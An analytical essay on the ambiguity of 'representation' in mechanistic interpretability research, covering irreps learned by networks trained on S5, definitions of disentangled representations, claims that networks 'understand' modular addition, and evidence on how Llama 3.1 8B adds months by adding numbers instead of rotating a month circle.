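### From the weights to "the network learned ρ"

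Suppose a neuron's list has the form u · ρ(a)w, where ρ is the standard irrep. The list gives one number for each permutation a, but ρ(a) has 16 entries, so we would need 16 linearly independent lists to work out the whole matrix. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices from the hidden layer of the main S5 network with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, so the neurons in that layer meet this requirement.

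Chughtai and colleagues use "learned" more loosely when they count which irreps appeared in 50 training runs. They count an irrep as learned if the network's scores have a correlation above 0.005 with the irrep's character. A network of coset detectors could pass this test. The loose sense is good enough for asking whether networks trained on the same task end up with the same solution, because two networks whose scores follow different characters must differ in some way, whatever produces the scores. But they need the strict sense to conclude that all of their networks implement GCR, and they don't have the evidence for irreps with more than one dimension.

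Stander and colleagues are more careful on this point. They say an irrep "appears in the Fourier transform of the model's weights", which is a claim about weighted sums, and deny that the matrices are "realized anywhere in the weights".

He and colleagues (2026) change sense more gradually in their introduction. In the first paragraph, they ask what "internal representations" networks extract from raw inputs, and how these support computation. In the third, they identify the wave patterns in networks that do modular addition as irreps, and ask whether a network trained on any finite group will "discover the irreducible representations of G". They answer yes, and say their theorem "characterizes representation learning across arbitrary finite groups". By this point, "representation learning" could mean learning useful activation vectors or learning irreps.

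The theorem does constrain activation vectors, because the vector for an element a consists of every neuron's value at a, and each neuron's values come from a single irrep. But the theorem describes each neuron separately. For the vector to determine ρ(a), enough neurons must converge to ρ with different choices of u and w. This seems likely in a very wide network with random starting weights, but it is an extra assumption for groups in which the order of multiplication matters. The proof that answers the computation part of the opening question also covers only groups in which order doesn't matter. He and colleagues have shown which patterns the weights fall into, but the wording makes it easy to credit them with a general account of how networks use those patterns.

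### From "a representation of G" to "the network represents G"

In algebra, the map ρ represents the group. Chen and colleagues' paper on multiplication modulo a composite number defines a representation in this sense, as a homomorphism, but its introduction treats the network as what represents, saying that earlier work found that models "represent the group elements using Fourier features". If this means that the activation vectors contain sines and cosines, the earlier work supports it, and Chen and colleagues need no stronger claim.

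To read the sentence as a claim about content, we need to know what makes the states stand for group elements. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a pattern of activity is a representation only if it carries information about something, the network uses it, and it could misrepresent that thing. Measuring how much of the embeddings' structure the sines and cosines explain is relevant only to the first requirement.

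The senses are especially easy to confuse in these networks because the inputs are group elements, so the activation vector for a permutation a and the matrix ρ(a) are both "a representation of a". If a network instead receives pictures of a world, and the group consists of changes to that world, the activation vectors encode the states of the world and the matrices encode the changes.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, considered networks of this kind. Researchers call a network's activation vectors disentangled if separate parts of them deal with separate aspects of the input, such as an object's position and its colour. Higgins and colleagues wanted an exact definition. They imagined a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and can change colour in steps around a colour wheel. An object that leaves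 one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. The changes form a group G. Let f be the map that takes each state of the world w to the activation vector that it produces. Higgins and colleagues require that

```
g · f(w) = f(g · w)   for every change g and every state w
```

On the right, we change the world and then encode it, while on the left, we encode it first and then apply a corresponding change to the activation vector. The vectors are disentangled if they also split into parts so that horizontal moves affect only one part, vertical moves another, and colour changes a third.

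Suppose the grid has five columns and five rows, and there are five colours. We can encode the column x as the pair (cos 72x°, sin 72x°), and the row and colour in the same way, for six numbers in total. Moving one column right rotates the first pair by 72 degrees and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. The rotations form a group representation of G, and the encoding is disentangled.

Higgins and colleagues point out that the equation by itself is easy to satisfy. If every state has its own activation vector, we can use the equation to define what each change does to the vectors, which is how random numbers can be given a group representation. With 125 linearly independent random vectors, one for each state, we can even write each change as a matrix. But these vectors would not meet the full definition of linear disentanglement. Over the complex numbers, G has 125 irreps, all of which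 would appear, and only 13 of them involve no more than one of the three kinds of change. So the definition is hard to satisfy mainly because it requires the parts to be separate.

In Higgins and colleagues' definition, f(w) is whatever activation vector occurs when the world is in state w. They call f "an agent's representation", which sounds like the agent's view of the world. But an agent that encoded every red object the way another agent encodes green ones would have a different f without being wrong about anything. The definition also doesn't require anything to use the vectors. Their argument isn't affected, since they were defining disentanglement and didn't need a theory of content. But it would be a mistake to cite the definition as an account of what it takes for an agent to represent the world.

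### Later work on symmetries

Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, state the definition more carefully, with one map from observations to activation vectors and another from G to "a linear representation (in the algebraic sense)". They are less careful in the introduction, where they write that we have to find a faithful representation of the factors that generate our data in order to structure "the representation one has of the environment". The first "representation" probably means something like a group representation, and the second an activation vector. "Faithful" could mean that different changes get different matrices, or just that the representation is accurate.

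The network that Quessard and colleagues built uses a group representation. It turns a picture into an activation vector, multiplies the vector by a matrix for each move that follows, and turns the result into a predicted picture. They trained it on pictures of a ball on a 10×10 grid whose edges wrap around, with a penalty for matrices that rotated the vectors in more than one plane. The matrices for moving up and down became rotations by 36 degrees in one plane, and those for moving left and right became rotations by 36 degrees in another. Ten steps in the same direction make a full turn and bring the ball back to where it started.

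The researchers programmed in the matrix multiplication and training only chose the matrices, so nobody has to trace the multiplication through the neurons. This network could also be wrong in a clear sense. If it had learned a rotation of 35 degrees, ten steps to the right would leave the vector 10 degrees short, and the network might predict that the ball was in the wrong place. The evidence that the network uses a group representation is therefore much better here than in the S5 networks, though partly because the researchers built it in.

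*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proved that still pictures are not enough to learn the kind of representation that Higgins and colleagues defined. Suppose an object's colour changes from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. The two worlds can produce the same set of still pictures, but an encoding and a set of changes that satisfy the equation in one world will fail in the other. Whether a network has a representation in this sense therefore depends on how its world behaves as well as on its activation vectors. This makes the definition closer to the philosopher's sense, although it still leaves out use.

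### Discovery and understanding

Stander and colleagues recall that they first noticed that the networks' activity was concentrated on particular irreps, and that only later could they "attach semantic meaning to this phenomenon". They had found that the neurons were responding to particular subgroups. Here the researchers attach the meaning to a pattern in their data. The sentence doesn't imply that the network's states mean anything, and Egan could accept it as it stands.

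Their abstract goes further and says that the models "discover the true subgroup structure of the full group". In one sense, this only means that training produced neurons that sort permutations by coset, which is all the paper's explanation of the networks requires. But a mathematician who discovered the subgroup structure of S5 would know, for instance, which of its 156 subgroups contain which others. The experiments don't suggest that any state of the network is about these containment relations.

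The same applies to the claim that networks discover irreps. He and his colleagues explain the result by how training changes random starting weights. If that counts as discovery, then evolution discovered a group representation when *Lavatera* evolved a daily clock. The word can be used this way, but it doesn't imply that the network or the plant knows any mathematics.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue explicitly for understanding. They distinguish three kinds: having concepts, connecting concepts into facts, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. Their case for the third kind, which they call "principled understanding", rests largely on their main example, the modular-addition circuit in the small transformer that Nanda and others trained on addition modulo 113.

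They argue that the circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". The circuit replaces a large collection of memorised sums with one compact procedure, and it gives the right answer for sums that were not in the training data. They also think it meets factivity, the condition that understanding must rest on truths. The circuit relies on the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, which are true.

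The argument from factivity is weak. Every working mechanism depends on certain things being true. The clock in *Lavatera* works because the earth turns once every 24 hours, but the plant doesn't understand that the earth turns. Factivity counts in the network's favour only if the network represents the identities or accepts them in some way, and their truth doesn't show that it does.

It is also uncertain whether the circuit uses these identities. Beckmann and Queloz say that the network can encode them directly into its weights, but the identities require a kind of multiplication that nobody has traced through ReLU neurons for irreps with more than one dimension. If the network reaches its answers in another way, it still compresses the table and generalises, but the argument then depends on whether that is enough for understanding.

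Beckmann and Queloz limit their conclusion by calling the network's understanding "crystallized", because training fixes it and the network can't then find new principles. They also don't say that the network understands group theory, which would presumably involve applying what it had learned to more than one group. A network trained on addition modulo 113 can't accept the elements of another group as inputs.

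### A substitution test

We can check a passage by replacing each "representation" with "homomorphism into matrices", then with "activation vector", and then with "state that stands for something", adjusting the verb "represent" to match. Different occurrences may need different replacements, which is harmless if no conclusion depends on them meaning the same thing. If the premises are true with one replacement and the conclusion follows only with another, the argument needs a further premise.

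Chughtai and colleagues write that the sign neurons represent a combination of the signs of a, b and ab, "but not any other representation". The noun "representation" only makes sense here as "homomorphism into matrices". The verb "represent" has to be about activations, since neurons aren't homomorphisms. The sentence can be rewritten as "The activations of the sign neurons are weighted sums of the signs of a, b and ab, and no other homomorphism into matrices contributes to them." This is true to within a tiny fraction of the variance. The rewritten sentence supports Chughtai and colleagues' conclusion, that the neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each irrep, just as well as the original does, whether or not the neurons stand for anything.

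A more problematic example is Beckmann and Queloz's claim that the network "discovered that by representing numbers on circles" it could turn a two-step problem, adding and then taking the remainder, into a one-step problem.

| Replacement for "representing numbers on circles" | Does it simplify the problem? | Does it show that the network discovered this? |
|---|---|---|
| Using a homomorphism from numbers to rotations | Yes, because angles wrap around by themselves | No, because a map can simplify a problem without any state being about the simplification |
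| Having activation vectors that lie on circles | Only if their arrangement preserves addition | No |
| Having states that stand for numbers | No, because arbitrary codes could also stand for numbers | Only if the network also has a state that stands for the simplification |

The homomorphism explains why the problem becomes simpler, but discovering that the problem becomes simpler requires a state with content. The word "representing" can refer to either the homomorphism or such a state, so the sentence seems to need no further argument. Beckmann and Queloz could delete it and keep their points about compression and generalisation, but the paper would give less of an impression that the network has had an insight.

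*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proposes that any claim about a representation should state which space the representation belongs to, which changes of coordinates make no difference, how the researchers found it, and what they are asserting about it. For the S5 network, we could say that the matrices of the standard irrep can be read off the hidden layer up to a change of coordinates, but not which neuron holds the top-left entry of a matrix, because that entry depends on the coordinates. The "group" in the title consists of changes to our description and is unrelated to the group that a network learns to multiply. These requirements would prevent some confusion about what "learned ρ" means, but a claim could meet all of them without settling whether the states stand for anything.

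### Adding on circles in a language model

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether Llama 3.1 8B calculates with a circular arrangement of activation vectors when it answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had found that the model's activation vectors for the months lie on a circle. If we place month k at 30k degrees, moving forward by one month is a rotation by 30 degrees, and these rotations form a faithful group representation of addition modulo 12. The model could therefore find the answer by rotating August through six steps, but the circle alone does not show that it does.

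Feucht and colleagues found that a model asked which month comes six months after August adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than doing the addition on a circle of months. They located the part of the model's activity that carries the answer and copied it from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The model then tended to output the sum, such as 14, and the copying never made it more likely to name a month. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both correspond to September. The circle of months was present at the word "August", but at the end of the question, where the addition happens, it appeared only several layers after the model had combined the two inputs.

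The model's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. On questions that move forward by at most twelve months, it was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when the answer went past December. On a circle, going from December to January is no harder than any other step. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96.

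The addition itself does involve circles, but they belong to the integers and not to the months. For a circle with period T, the integer n corresponds to a rotation by 360n/T degrees. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Four of them place the numbers in 6 + 8 = 14 as follows:

| Period | 6 | 8 | 14 | Some other numbers in the same place as 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
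| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 2, 4, 6 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 19 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 24, 34 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 114, 214 |

In each row, the angles for 6 and 8 add up to the angle for 14, after we remove any full turns. Each circle therefore gives a group representation of the integers under addition. None of them is faithful, because numbers that differ by T get the same rotation. Combining all six circles still doesn't give a faithful group representation, because they all repeat after 100. Consistent with this, when Feucht and colleagues copied the activity for 14 into an addition problem, the model also became more likely to answer 114. They suggest that tracking hundreds is unnecessary when the model is working with months.

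*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's own summary of this research, says that the model uses "a group of circles" to represent a number. Here "group" just means several. The summary also reports that the researchers could change the model's answers by moving its activity around the circles, but only by making the circles many times larger than normal, so other parts of the activity may matter too.

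Under the substitution test, "Llama represents the months on a circle" is true of activation vectors, and we can define a homomorphism on them. It doesn't follow that Llama calculates with this circle, and the experiments show that it doesn't.

There is better evidence that the model's activity stands for a sum. Feucht and colleagues looked for the relevant activity separately in each task, so nothing guaranteed that the activity for a sum of months would work in an ordinary addition problem. When it does, the model's later layers are using it as a number. This also helps locate errors. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model answers wrongly, but its activity can still produce the correct sum, 30, in an addition problem. This happened in 63% of the tests on month questions that the model had answered wrongly. In those cases, it seems reasonable to say that the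 model got the sum right and made its mistake in converting it to a month.
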